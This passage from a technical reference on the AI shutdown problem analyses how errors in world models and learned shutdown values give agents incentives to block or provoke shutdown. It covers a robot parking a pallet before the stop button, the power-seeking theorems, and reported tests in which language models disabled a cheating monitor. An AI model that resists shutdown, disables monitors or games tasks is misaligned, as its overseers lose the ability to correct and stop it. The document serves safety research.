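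Xu and colleagues caution that the result shows only that the data allow a fit that ignores the action; a trained network need not adopt that fit. The network uses the same parameters in every context, so it can apply what it learned in related contexts, and regularisation (a training penalty that favours simpler fits) may also help. A policy that acts partly at random may also violate the assumption behind the result. These points give serious reason for hope about the button, because twenty presses in twenty different situations have the button in common, and "the robot stops when the button is down" is a simple rule for a network to find.

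Contrasting examples would rule out the fit that ignores the action, but a handful of them have little effect on training. In a second proposition, Xu and colleagues consider pairs of records with the same context, different actions and opposite outcomes. A predictor that ignores the action does best by outputting 50 per cent for both, which gives a loss of 2 log 2, or about 1.39, per pair. Twenty such pairs in a million records would add less than 0.00003 to the average loss.

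The predictions of at least one released model seem to barely depend on the action. Xu and colleagues took 40 recorded episodes of a two-armed robot and edited the actions by freezing them, reversing their order or opening both grippers. The model's predicted value for task success changed by less than 0.01. They didn't run the edited actions on the robot, so the test shows that the model is insensitive to the edits, but not that its predictions are wrong. They then retrained other models on failures they had confirmed by running the actions.

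### Failures that the model imagines as successes

In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured a related error in models that predict video of a robot at work. Their measure, optimism bias, is the share of failure-inducing actions for which the predicted video shows the task succeeding. They start with a recorded action that worked, keep the opening scene and change the action so that it should fail. The six changes are a weak grip, an early release, a slip while carrying, unsteady contact, a tilted wrist and an approach that overshoots. For models that take text instructions, they describe the same failures in words.

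In a pilot study, trained annotators compared the videos that four models produced for the original and the altered actions. In the results table, the rate of optimism bias ranges from 15 per cent for DreamDojo-14B to 50 per cent for Wan2.1-14B. The rate for a third model, Happy Horse, is 35.7 per cent in the table but 62.1 per cent in the text. Annotators found 96.6 per cent of Happy Horse's videos physically plausible, so even the lower rate shows that plausible video does not guarantee that a model has taken the action into account.

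Across the whole benchmark, annotators made 16,704 judgements on 906 videos. Yang and colleagues used these judgements to check automated judges, then applied the automated judges to 12 model configurations. They report that optimism bias is widespread and that larger models are not reliably better at following actions.

They suspect the training data, which consist mostly of successful demonstrations because failures are rare or collectors filter them out. On their account, the model's prediction is roughly a product of two parts:

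p(video | scene, action) ∝ p_prior(video | scene) · p_residual(video | scene, action)

The model's prediction combines what usually follows such a scene with the remaining effect of the action. If the scene alone makes success 99 times as likely as failure, and the action favours failure by 20 to 1, the model still gives success a probability of 83 per cent.

This explanation is plausible, but the pilot study doesn't test it, since it compares finished models without varying their training data. Hansen and Wang, whom Xu and colleagues cite, also link world models' hallucinations to data coverage.

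The altered actions also might not all fail. Yang and colleagues use basic physics to decide that an altered action must fail. Xu and colleagues ran the same six kinds of alteration in a simulator, with their own scale of severity, and only 158 of 336 attempts failed at the strongest setting. If some of the alterations in *MiraBench* are similarly mild, some of the predicted successes would be correct.

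All of these results concern objects that a robot drops or mishandles, and none of the tests involved a stop button. In a warehouse log, "the robot keeps working" would correspond to success. A robot halfway down an aisle has nearly always driven on, so the button signal has to outweigh those examples. But a button is a much clearer signal than a slightly weak grip, so a model may well learn from only a few examples that the button stops the robot. The results are more relevant to what happens next, such as whether a half-lowered load slides, because that depends on the same kind of physical detail as the failures in *MiraBench*.

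### What is an unseen shutdown worth?

Even if an agent's model correctly predicts a clean stop, the agent still has to assign that outcome a value. If the designers write U_S as a formula, the agent only needs to predict the state the formula applies to. If a reward predictor learns U_S from scored examples that include no shutdowns, any value it gives a stopped robot fits the training data equally well.

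Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, make a similar argument about the goals that agents learn. They treat a goal as a reward function, which may differ from the one used in training. Their "training-compatible goal set" contains every reward function under which the trained agent's actions were the best available in all the states it visited. Swapping the rewards of states it never visited doesn't change what happened in training, so the resulting function is also in the set.

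Experimenters trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level, so everything the agent did in training was compatible with both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent went to the end instead of to the coin.

Krakovna and Kramar then imagine an agent in a new state, where it can shut down or carry on. All the states it can reach from there are also new, and no reward is negative. The agent enters the shutdown state only once, but it can return to some of the other states repeatedly. Suppose the agent is a robot whose learned goal gives 10 points for the shutdown state and 0.05 points for each step in a charging bay, where it could stay forever. With γ = 0.99, staying in the bay is worth 5 points, so the robot shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, the bay is worth 1,000 points and shutdown 0.05, so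 the robot avoids shutdown. Both goals fit the training data equally well, because the robot has never visited either state.

The same swap works for every state that the agent can revisit often enough. If there are n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that avoid it. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set therefore avoid shutdown, which is 90 per cent when n is 9. To turn this share into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal in the set.

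Krakovna and Kramar list this among the simplifying assumptions they would like later work to relax. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, calls their result analytic rather than experimental. It leaves open whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as a cost. It also notes a caution from Alexander Turner, whose theorems Krakovna and Kramar build on, that trained policies may not be optimising reward at all.

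Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption of equal probability. Thorstad gives the example of a person who comes across an unattended pet albino snake for the first time and could steal it, kill it, scare children with it or walk away. Someone who has learned not to steal other things will leave the snake alone. If training placed no constraint on new situations, an artificial agent would walk away at most half the time, and less often with each further option. Thorstad argues that leading AI agents, like people, learn general features, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. An agent could therefore work out from related situations that it should honour a shutdown request.

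This is a strong objection to the uniform draw, and the probability of n/(n + 1) depends on that draw. But generalising from related situations can also give a wrong answer. A warehouse robot has often stood still at closed doors or blocked aisles and earned nothing while waiting. Its reward predictor could reasonably also predict 0 points for stopping with its load lowered, although the designers would give 10. Thorstad accepts the related concern that current training may offer little experience of shutdown requests, and welcomes proposals to include more. Thorstad's objection is that Krakovna and Kramar's theorem does nothing to establish this concern.

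The warehouse robot also breaks another of the theorem's assumptions, that no familiar state is reachable from the new one. After its first press, the robot could ignore the button and drive back to aisles it knows well. From the data, the robot can learn that carrying on is worth 100 points, so only the reward for shutting down is uncertain. If the learned reward for any state lies between 0 and 1, as it does for ordinary deliveries, a single visit to the shutdown state is worth at most 1 point. Carrying on is therefore always worth more, however likely each goal is, as long as rewards stay within that range.

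## What does an error about shutdown do to the agent's incentives?

Suppose the warehouse robot's world model badly overestimates the value of a shutdown. This error does not necessarily give the robot a reason to interfere with the button. If the compensation and the plan come from the same model, the error cancels out, and the robot stays indifferent by its own estimate. If they come from different models, a difference between the models' estimates can give the robot a reason to avoid the button or to seek it.

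### Why a single model's errors cancel

The algebra here is this reference's own, built on the compensation formula from Soares and colleagues. Write V_N for the estimated value of carrying on and V_S for the estimated value of shutting down. Model 1 calculates the compensation and model 2 makes the plan, so V1_S is model 1's estimate for shutdown and V2_S is model 2's. The compensation is

C = V1_N − V1_S

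If an action leads to a press with probability p, the planner expects it to score

(1 − p) · V2_N + p · (V2_S + C)

Substituting for C and collecting the terms that contain p gives

V2_N + p · [(V1_N − V2_N) − (V1_S − V2_S)]

The term in square brackets is the residual incentive per unit of press probability. The robot gains by making a press more likely when this term is positive and less likely when it is negative.

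When the two models are the same, the bracket is zero and only V2_N is left. The shutdown estimate drops out, so an error of any size in it doesn't change what the robot does before a press. Soares and colleagues prove a matching result for their three-step agent. Until that agent observes a press, it acts exactly like one that maximises U_N and believes nobody will press the button. The proof uses the agent's own beliefs and doesn't assume they are true.

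Errors that the two models share also cancel. If both were trained on the same skewed log and both overestimate the value of shutdown by 55 points, V1_S − V2_S is still zero. Errors that differ between the models do not cancel, and these are likely to be largest where data are scarce. Two models trained on millions of ordinary steps should assign nearly the same value to continuing. But if the log contains only ten shutdowns, all clean, it is consistent with a shutdown value anywhere from 7.4 to 10 points, so two models could both fit it and still differ by 2.6 points.

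### A robot that learns about ramps

Suppose the designers score carrying on at 100 points, a clean stop at 60 and a botched stop at 0. The robot moves to a site with steep ramps, where only one stop in twelve is clean, so the true expected value of a shutdown is 5 points. The compensation model was trained on flat floors and predicts a clean stop every time. It therefore sets the compensation at 100 − 60 = 40 points instead of the correct 95.

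If the robot plans with the same model, it expects 60 + 40 = 100 points after a press, the same as it expects from carrying on. It therefore has no reason to touch the button, although it would actually get only 45 points on average after a press.

Now suppose that the planner has learned about the ramps and the compensation model has not. The planner correctly expects a press to bring 5 + 40 = 45 points, so the residual incentive is −55. With a 10 per cent chance of a press, the robot's expected score is

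0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 45 = 94.5

The robot can prevent the press by parking a pallet in front of the button. It loses 3 points by doing this but still expects a total of 97, so it parks the pallet. Learning the truth about shutdown has made this robot less safe because only half of the system learned it.

A small error may not change what the robot does. In this example, using the pallet benefits the robot only if a press brings less than 70 points, so the compensation can be up to 30 points too low before the robot blocks the button. The break-even point follows from a proof by Soares and colleagues, who note that the payoff for shutdown must be more exact when the agent loses little by manipulation. If using the pallet lowered the robot's score by only half a point, the robot would block the button once the error exceeded 5 points.

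Underestimating the value of shutdown has the opposite effect. Suppose the compensation model was trained on the ramps and predicts 5 points for a stop, but the robot now works on a flat floor, where every stop is clean and scores 60. The compensation is 95, so a planner that knows the floor expects 155 points from a press. With a 10 per cent chance of a press, the robot expects 105.5 points. If it can give up 3 points to make a press certain, it expects 152. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent with this incentive and no way to press its own button might deliberately do harm to make its programmers shut it down. The robot could, for example, start dropping parcels at the supervisor's feet to get the button pressed.

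These two errors are the same size but create unequal incentives. When the chance of a press is already 10 per cent, the robot can gain at most 0.1 × 55 = 5.5 points by preventing one and up to 0.9 × 55 = 49.5 by causing one. When the chance is one in a thousand, the figures are 0.055 and almost 55. Underestimating shutdown may therefore be the more dangerous mistake when people hardly ever press the button, provided the robot has some way to provoke a press.

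Planning can also turn random errors into an incentive. Suppose the residual incentive varies across 1,000 places in the warehouse, normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest value will typically be about 16 points. A planner that compares all these places will favour the one where a press appears most valuable, even though the errors average out to zero. This is an example of the problem Holtman warned about, in which an agent exploits noise in the weak parts of its model.

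### How the plan and the compensation come apart

A designer might freeze the compensation model after checking it, so that later training cannot corrupt it. If the planner keeps learning, the two will diverge, as they did on the ramps. This can happen even when both are exactly right about shutdown, because the value of carrying on also changes. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an indifferent agent wins the lottery and so gains a reason to prevent its shutdown. If the planner's estimate of the value of carrying on rises from 100 to 140 and the frozen model's stays at 100, the residual incentive is −40. The designer can avoid this by updating the compensation model whenever the planner changes.

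The mismatch can also appear in a system with only one world model. Many agents learn partly through a critic, a network that estimates the total reward to come from each state. Suppose the critic trains on realised returns, the rewards the robot actually collected. After each press on the ramps, the robot collects 5 points on average for the stop and 40 in compensation. The critic learns that a press is worth 45, although the world model predicts 100. The realised returns in effect replace model 2's predictions, and the residual incentive equals the world model's whole error.

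This would happen slowly. If someone presses the button only once every 50,000 steps, the critic has few examples to teach it that a press leads to low reward. The shortage of data that caused the error also delays its effect, so the robot could pass months of tests and only later begin avoiding the button.

Another source of disagreement is separately trained value heads, which are network outputs that each estimate one kind of value. A designer might train one head for carrying on, a second for shutting down, and a third for the compensated score that the planner maximises. Even with the same log, the heads start from different random weights and may be trained on the data in a different order. They will tend to agree where there are many examples but may differ widely on the few presses. A simple repair that follows from the algebra is to leave out the third head and calculate the compensated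 value of the shutdown branch from the other two. That value then equals V_N exactly, whatever the shutdown head estimates.

### After the press

Indifference affects only what the agent does before the shutdown button is pressed. After that, the compensation is fixed and the agent follows U_S alone, so its errors about shutdown no longer cancel out.

Suppose the shutdown button is pressed while the robot is halfway up a ramp with its fork raised. Its model predicts 60 points for cutting the power at once and 58 for lowering the load first, which takes a little longer. The robot therefore cuts the power, but this makes the load slide off, and the actual score is 0. The load falls even though the robot was indifferent to the button and obeyed immediately.

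An indifferent agent also has no reason to gather information about shutdown, just as the robot had no reason to repair its worn brake. A few practice stops on the ramp would show the robot that its brake slips, but they would take time away from deliveries, and the compensation cancels whatever they add to the expected value of shutdown. The robot will therefore not make these stops to collect the missing data unless somebody else arranges them.

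### Setting the value of shutdown by rule

A designer can set V_S directly instead of estimating it. In the simplest version of the shutdown problem, Soares and colleagues give the agent a high score for any final action that counts as shutting down and a low score for anything else. The agent can always choose such an action, so its score after a press is known in advance. If the compensation model and the planner both use this number, V1_S − V2_S is zero, even if the log contains no shutdowns. The remaining term compares two estimates of the value of carrying on, for which data are plentiful.

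A score based only on the agent's final action is good enough for a machine that stops in the same way everywhere, but it fails when an orderly shutdown depends on circumstances. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if the shutdown signal arrives while it is constructing a building. Halting all its machinery at once could endanger people nearby, and dismantling what it has built could require parts of the agent to keep running for hours or days. Such a score also ignores what the agent did earlier, such as creating a successor that nobody can shut down.

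If the rule gives the warehouse robot 60 points for switching off, the robot gets all 60 even if it switches off with a parcel in the air. The designers can add conditions, such as the load being on the floor, the brake holding and the aisle being clear. But then the robot has to predict which of its actions will meet those conditions, so V_S depends on its world model again. A hand-written stopping routine avoids this dependence, but the engineers then have to foresee the situations that the robot would otherwise have to predict.

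### Scoring actions as if the agent could refuse

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) removes the value of shutdown from the agent's score. The method converts an existing goal into one that accepts "updates", which include both shutdown and changes of goal. It applies only to updates sent through channels the designers have designated, such as the wall button.

The construction begins by giving the agent a free way to refuse. Each action now has two parts: what to do, and whether to accept any update that arrives while doing it. Let Q(s, a, refuse) be the total discounted reward that the agent expects under its original goal if it takes action a in state s, refuses any update and carries on as before. The new reward is

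R(s, a, refuse) = Q(s, a, refuse)

R(s, a, accept) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ

The agent gets the refusal value whether or not it refuses, plus a small positive bonus δ if it accepts. It also becomes myopic, meaning its discount factor is 0 and it cares only about this one reward. It can still act sensibly over long periods because the reward contains a forecast of the long term.

In the warehouse, suppose again that carrying on is worth 100 points and blocking the button costs 3, and let δ be 1. The robot has four options:

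| Action | If it refuses updates | If it accepts updates |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver parcels directly | 100 | 101 |
| Block the button, then deliver | 97 | 98 |

The robot's best option is to deliver directly and accept a shutdown if one comes. Blocking the button loses 3 points that the robot would keep if it refused the shutdown instead. Refusing loses the bonus. The robot has no reason to provoke a press, because it receives the bonus for being willing to accept a shutdown, whether or not anyone presses the button. None of the four numbers depends on what a shutdown is worth.

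Hudson proves that an agent with the new goal accepts updates and that, until the first request arrives, it scores as well under the original goal as if it had pursued that goal directly. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on its own survival. The performance result also assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions the same way regardless of its goal. Hudson also shows that the agent gains nothing from an action that alters its own goal or critic, because it receives its reward after choosing the action but before carrying it out.

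Like Holtman's version of the compensation, the method requires a prediction of how much reward follows if someone presses the button and the robot carries on, which an obedient robot never observes. Refusing and accepting have identical results on any step without a request, so, as Hudson points out, each such step can train both estimates. To cover the remaining cases, Hudson suggests that choosing "accept" should take effect only some of the time during training, so that the critic still gets data on refusals. In a real warehouse, this would mean a stop button that sometimes does nothing, which is hard to justify outside a simulator or a planned exercise.

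A mistake in this prediction can restore the incentive to block the button. Suppose the critic has seen few refusals and expects them to fail a fraction f of the time, leaving the robot shut down and earning nothing. With a 10 per cent chance of a press, direct delivery then has a refusal value of 100 − 10f. If f is above 0.3, the value falls below 97 and the robot blocks the button. The transformation replaces a question about shutdown with one about refusal, which helps only if refusals are easier to observe or simulate.

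Hudson tested the method in two gridworlds, simple simulated maps of square tiles. In one, an agent had to cross two tiles to reach its goal, and each tile had a 90 per cent chance of triggering a shutdown. Only one of the tiles was a designated channel, and the agent could press a button to disable either one. The agent was meant to disable only the undesignated tile and accept a shutdown from the other.

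With both tiles active, agents trained with the transformation accepted shutdown in 89 per cent of 64 training runs, almost every time a request could be expected. Ordinary agents accepted in 6 per cent. Agents with no option to refuse disabled the designated tile in 62.5 per cent of runs, as the theory of incentives predicts. This rose to about 80 per cent when the undesignated tile was already off.

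A reward of 128 points for accepting shutdown, four times the value of the goal, also failed. Agents accepted shutdown in only 9 per cent of runs. The others continued to the goal, although in theory they should have stepped back onto the tile until it shut them down. All the agents had first practised routes on which they refused shutdown, and they may not have explored enough afterwards to discover the larger reward, so the result is weak evidence about what such a reward does after longer training.

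In the other gridworld, the agent collected fruit. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision had a 90 per cent chance of sending an update that would make the agent avoid unripe fruit from then on. In the version with the most fruit, agents that could not refuse updates picked only 0.33 pieces of supervised fruit per episode, compared with about five of each of the other kinds. They had learned to avoid the update by avoiding the supervisor. Agents with the transformation accepted an update in about 98 per cent of episodes. Agents with a large reward for updating did nearly as well, but Hudson found that they often ignored ripe fruit next to them to look for supervised fruit, a mild form of the button-seeking expected when the reward for shutdown is too large.

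When fruit was scarcer, there were fewer opportunities for an update, and acceptance among the agents with the large reward fell from 96 to 74 per cent. With the transformation, it fell only from 98 to 95 per cent. Hudson attributes the larger drop to those agents rarely receiving their reward. The transformation gives its bonus at every step where the agent is willing to accept, so learning to accept does not depend on frequent requests. This is encouraging for rare shutdowns, although requests in these maps were still far more common than one in 50,000 steps.

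Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models knew how to disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time. When the prompt described the transformed version of the goal, the rate fell to 1 per cent, although the models still cheated in about nine in ten attempts. The models received this goal in the prompt and not through training, so the test shows only that they can act on such a goal when told to.

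Even a perfect version of the transformation would leave two gaps. First, it covers only designated ways of shutting the agent down. In the gridworld, the agent was meant to disable the undesignated tile. If the warehouse replaces its wall button with a phone app and nobody designates the app, the robot keeps its full incentive to prevent shutdowns sent that way. Second, the method doesn't cover what happens after the robot accepts shutdown. The shutdown policy that takes over must lower the load safely, and it needs data about shutdown as much as before.

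### Making obedience outweigh the task

Compensation works by balancing the two branches exactly, which is why a small mismatch can tip it. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes making safety so heavy that moderate errors cannot outweigh it. The agent has five separately learned scores, or utility heads:

- U1 is +1 if the agent waits for human approval, and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off;
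- U2 penalises any change in whether the off switch would work;
- U3 rewards truthful messages;
- U4 penalises side effects, measured by how far an action changes what could be achieved on a range of other goals;
- U5 is the reward for the task, which always lies between −B and B.

The agent maximises the weighted sum α1U1 + … + α5U5. The weights decrease from α1 to α5, with gaps large enough that no gain on the task can make up for acting without approval.

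Nayebi then bounds the probability that an agent with imperfect heads fails in a single round. A failure here means acting without approval, switching itself off, lying, or causing a side effect that U4 penalises. The bound is

P(failure) ≤ C · ε, where ε = ε_ctrl + 4ε_model and C = 1/Δ1 + 1/Δ2 + 1/Δ3

The planning error ε_ctrl is how far the agent's plan falls short of the best possible one. The model error ε_model is the largest error in the weighted sum over all possible histories. The three Δs are safety margins calculated from the weights. For example, with B = 1 and weights of 34, 18, 17, 12 and 1, the margins can be 20, 20 and 10, so C is 0.2. If both errors are 0.05, ε is 0.25 and the agent fails at most 5 per cent of the time.

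The theorem requires a limit on the worst-case error "over all possible histories", which is a hard condition to meet when shutdowns are rare. The abstract describes heads learned to a given mean-squared error, which is an average. Suppose the deference head U1 is wrong by 1 on 20 histories in a million. Its mean-squared error is only 0.00002, but the weight of 34 turns the error of 1 into a worst-case error of 34. The bound on the probability of failure is then 27, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The true probability may still be tiny because those histories are rare, but they may be the ones in which somebody is trying to stop the robot.

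The theorem for agents that act over many steps is even more restrictive. It requires every margin to exceed 2B_max · γ/(1 − γ), where B_max is α1 + α2 + α3 + α4 + Bα5. By this reference's own algebra, only very short-sighted agents can satisfy this. If the smallest margin is m, the definitions of the margins imply that α1 exceeds 2m and that α2, α3 and α4 each exceed m. B_max is then more than 5m, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/11. Such an agent values a reward one step away at less than a tenth of an immediate one, whereas the warehouse robot uses γ = 0.99. The bound also grows steeply with the number of steps, and at γ = 1/12 it multiplies the error by more than 22,000 over five steps.

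In the longer version of the paper, Nayebi calls the remaining challenge an ordinary machine-learning task of data coverage and generalisation. For shutdown, that task is the original problem, because to learn U2, for instance, the agent has to predict whether the switch would work if somebody used it. In the more guarded 2026 workshop version, Nayebi says that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models and presents the framework as a guide to what developers should estimate.

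Nayebi also suggests widening the gaps between the weights when epistemic uncertainty rises. This helps against errors in the task reward, but it can make things worse if the uncertain head receives more weight. In the example above, the bound is about 27 times the worst error in the deference head. Doubling that head's weight from 34 to 68 raises the bound to about 44 times that error, because the larger weight magnifies the head's mistakes as well.

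## Can a model tell that it does not know what shutdown leads to?

Nayebi's suggestion to change the weights when epistemic uncertainty rises requires a way to measure that uncertainty. A single world model does not provide one. It outputs a termination probability and a next state for any situation, whether or not similar situations appeared in its training data. The usual remedy is to train several models and compare their predictions. This can help when the log contains one or two presses of the shutdown button, but when it contains none, the models can all make the same wrong prediction.

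### How an ensemble measures disagreement

An ensemble is a set of models, often about five, with the same architecture and the same task. Each model starts from different random weights and trains on the data in a different order, so the models may learn different solutions. The average of their predictions is the forecast, and the spread of those predictions, called ensemble disagreement, is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

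For a quantity such as the braking distance after a press, each member m predicts a mean μ_m. With M members and an overall average μ̄, the disagreement is the variance of those means:

D_state = (1/M) Σ_m (μ_m − μ̄)²

If five members predict 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres, their predictions have a variance of 0.02 square metres, or a standard deviation of about 14 centimetres. Each member may also predict how much chance effects, such as a wet patch, will vary the distance. This predicted variation is aleatoric uncertainty and is not part of the formula.

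For a termination probability p, designers usually work with entropy, H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). Entropy is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum, 0.693, when p is one half. (With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.) The disagreement is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions:

D_end = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m)

If four members all output 0.5, both terms are 0.693, so the disagreement is 0. If two output 0.9 and two output 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but each member's entropy is only 0.325, so the disagreement is 0.368. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, similarly treats uncertainty as aleatoric when no member favours any answer and as epistemic when members give high probability to different answers.

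The designer can learn about the shutdown branch only by comparing the ensemble members on states where the button is pressed. In an ordinary rollout, the members may rightly agree closely because they are all predicting ordinary driving.

Disagreement also cannot reveal an error that every member shares. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated members produce narrow uncertainty estimates even when their common prediction is inaccurate. Shared errors cancel out of the compensation, but they can still make the robot stop badly after a press.

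### A log with no presses

In a log of a million steps without a button press, the episode continued after every step, so every ensemble member learns a termination probability close to 0. The button's position is an input that was 0 throughout the log. In a simple model that multiplies each input by a weight, training changes each weight in proportion to its input, so the button's weight stays at its random starting value.

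The model adds up its weighted inputs to get a score, the logit, which a final function converts to a probability. Suppose the score has fallen to −12 on ordinary steps, a probability of 6 in a million. If the members' random button weights lie between −1 and 1, the first press moves their scores to between −13 and −11, and their probabilities to between 2 and 17 in a million. Every member still predicts that the robot drives on, and their disagreement is at most a few millionths of a nat.

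Predictions of states and values have no such strong pull to one side, so the random weights may produce visible disagreement there. Its size means little, though. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, derives it exactly for linear models that fit their training data perfectly. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of α, the variance of the ensemble's predictions at a new input x is

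α² ‖P_N x‖²

where P_N x is the part of x that lies outside everything the training data covered. If the log covers all the ordinary inputs and never the button, that part is the button alone, and the variance is α². Doubling the scale of the starting weights would quadruple the reported variance, although the log contains exactly the same evidence about the brake. Young checked the formula on ensembles of 256 linear models and found a median error of 1.9 per cent.

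Young's main example resembles the warehouse robot's situation. All the training data come from one region, which for the robot would be ordinary driving. A hidden fact J, equally likely to be true or false, determines what happens in a second region, such as whether the brake holds once the power is off, but has no effect in the first. More driving data would leave the uncertainty about J at log 2, while observing one shutdown would remove it. The common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would reduce therefore needs to specify what kind of data. Young calls this kind of uncertainty mechanism-reducible, because only a different way of collecting data can remove it. In a related example with smooth curves, extra data from the familiar region raised the uncertainty slightly, from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats.

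A real stop depends on many hidden facts, such as the slope, the load and the floor, so pressing the shutdown button once would reveal only some of them.

Young then tested ensembles of eight small networks on a noisy version of the example, in which the outcome matches J nine times in ten. The true epistemic uncertainty is 0.368 nats. To represent it correctly, half the networks in an ensemble would have to predict a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, as in the four-member example above. The ensembles' estimate was 0.231 nats early in training and 0.00035 after 3,000 times as much training, while the true value stayed the same.

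This collapse differs slightly from the failure in the robot's log. Young's theorem on it covers networks trained across many problems in which J differs, so the members converge on a hedged forecast of 50 per cent rather than on "never ends". That forecast is reasonable, but the disagreement formula wrongly treats a shared 50 per cent as pure chance. Young adds that such a predictor passes every calibration test, since outcomes it gives a 50 per cent chance do happen half the time, and that no later recalibration can expose the problem.

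### One press, five members

Many designers also vary the data with a method called the bootstrap. For each member they draw n steps at random from a log of n steps, putting each one back before the next draw. Some steps turn up several times and others not at all. The chance that a given step never turns up is

(1 − 1/n)^n ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37

If the log contains a single press, each member has a 63 per cent chance of training on it. The chance that all five do is about 10 per cent (0.63⁵), and the chance that none does is less than 1 per cent. In the remaining cases, nearly nine in ten, only some members train on the press. If three members have learned that a press ends the episode and two still predict that nothing ends it, the average predicted probability that the press ends the episode is 0.6 and the disagreement is 0.67 nats, close to the maximum.

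The disagreement here correctly reflects that the whole prediction depends on one record in the log. However, the members whose samples left out the press lower the forecast to 60 per cent. Without resampling, every member trains on the press, and any disagreement can come only from the starting weights and the order of the data.

The uncertainty signal fades as the log gains button presses. With three presses, each ensemble member has about a 5 per cent chance of having none of them in its training data, and the chance that all five members have at least one is 77 per cent. With 20 presses, it is practically certain that they all do. By then the signal should have faded for predicting whether the robot stops when the button is down. But this is too soon for predicting what a half-lowered load does on a ramp, because the 20 presses may include one such case or none. If the members have all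 learned the general rule, they may still give the same confident answer.

With no presses in the log, the bootstrap adds nothing, because every resampled log also has none.

### A fixed random prior for each member

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) is motivated by this weakness. It points out that the bootstrap has no mechanism for uncertainty that does not come from the observed data. If an environment has given no reward so far, every ensemble member may learn to predict zero reward everywhere, just as the robot's ensemble learns "never ends".

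Their repair gives each member a second network, the prior function p_k, with random weights that training never changes. The member's prediction is the sum of this and its trainable network f_k:

prediction_k(x) = f_k(x) + p_k(x)

Training adjusts f_k until the sum fits the data. On ordinary steps, f_k cancels p_k's contribution, so the members agree. Where there are no data, nothing forces f_k to cancel p_k, and the sums can differ. For linear models with Gaussian noise, and with some noise added to the training data, Osband and colleagues prove that the procedure draws exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, which correctly describes the uncertainty that remains given the data.

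They tested the ensemble with prior functions on exploration, meaning the search for undiscovered rewards. In one family of problems, an agent had to take the right action up to 60 times in a row to reach a reward, and only this ensemble handled the longest versions. In another, the agent had to swing a hanging pole upright, and none of the other methods they tried earned a positive reward. These results show that priors can keep the members' predictions different where the data are uniformly zero. The experiments did not test whether priors do the same for predictions of endings.

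The prior would have to respond strongly to the button. If f_k ignores the button, a press shifts member k's score by the amount the press changes p_k. When these shifts have a standard deviation of 2 across members, a member needs a shift six standard deviations above the average to raise its score from −12 to 0, which is a 50 per cent chance of an ending, so the ensemble stays unanimous. With a standard deviation of 12, about one member in six crosses 50 per cent. The designer has to choose that scale and cannot check the choice against a log without presses. In Young's linear case, if the starting weights have scale α and the right scale is τ, the variance is wrong by a factor of (α/τ)². Osband and colleagues leave open which priors suit deep networks.

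A prior is easier to choose for the value of a stop, because the designers set the scores. If a clean stop earns 10 points and a botched one earns none, priors that spread the ensemble members' estimates over most of that range represent the ignorance fairly well. They would still fail if the button appeared in the network's input only as a small lamp in a camera image, because a random network's output would barely change in response to a few changed pixels.

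### Dropout, novelty and counts

Dropout gets a spread of predictions from a single network by switching off a random subset of its units on each pass. Osband and colleagues prove that duplicating the training data does not change this spread. A robot with ten recorded stops would therefore report the same uncertainty as one with a thousand in the same proportions. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* points out that neither dropout nor ensembles compare a new input with the training inputs. A designer has to test whether either method responds to an unfamiliar input.

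A novelty detector compares a new state with the training data, for instance by measuring the distance to the nearest training example. A button press can have little effect on that distance. If the nearest example to an ordinary new state is typically 10 units away across a hundred or so inputs, and a press changes one input by 1 unit, the distance grows from 10 to √101, or about 10.05. A state can also be novel without causing the model to make an error. Freshly painted walls, for example, are novel but don't affect the brake. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes a related argument against using epistemic uncertainty to find unfamiliar inputs, because that uncertainty shrinks as ordinary data accumulate, while unfamiliar inputs remain as possible as before.

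Counts measure rarity directly, and for a single known button they may be the best of these tools, since a count of recorded presses always changes at the first press. But it is hard to choose what to count. A total over all presses does not show that none happened on a ramp, while a separate count for each exact state is zero for nearly every state. Density models, which estimate how common a state is, generalize across similar states automatically. Osband and colleagues object that such a model does not learn from the task which differences between states matter.

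Another approach trains a second network, called a probe, to predict the world model's errors. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, attach a probe to a model that predicts robot video. For each small patch of a predicted frame, the probe outputs the probability that the patch lies within a chosen tolerance of the truth. They train it with proper scoring rules, which are losses whose expected value is lowest when the predictor reports the true probability. This method needs only one video model, an advantage when each has billions of parameters. They report that the probe was well calibrated on robot data and detected unfamiliar conditions on a real robot arm.

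However, calibration is averaged over all steps, so a probe that reports 99 per cent confidence on every step and is right on 99 per cent of them is perfectly calibrated, even if it is wrong on every press.

| Method | What it measures | Response to a first press |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | Spread from random starts and data order | Often none for endings; arbitrary in size for values |
| Bootstrap ensemble | The same, plus the effect of leaving records out | Nothing extra until the log holds a press |
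| Randomised priors | Spread that the data have not removed | Yes, if the priors respond strongly to the button |
| Dropout | Sensitivity to switching off units | Often none for endings |
| Distance to training data | Unfamiliarity of the whole input | Weak, unless the designer gives the button extra weight |
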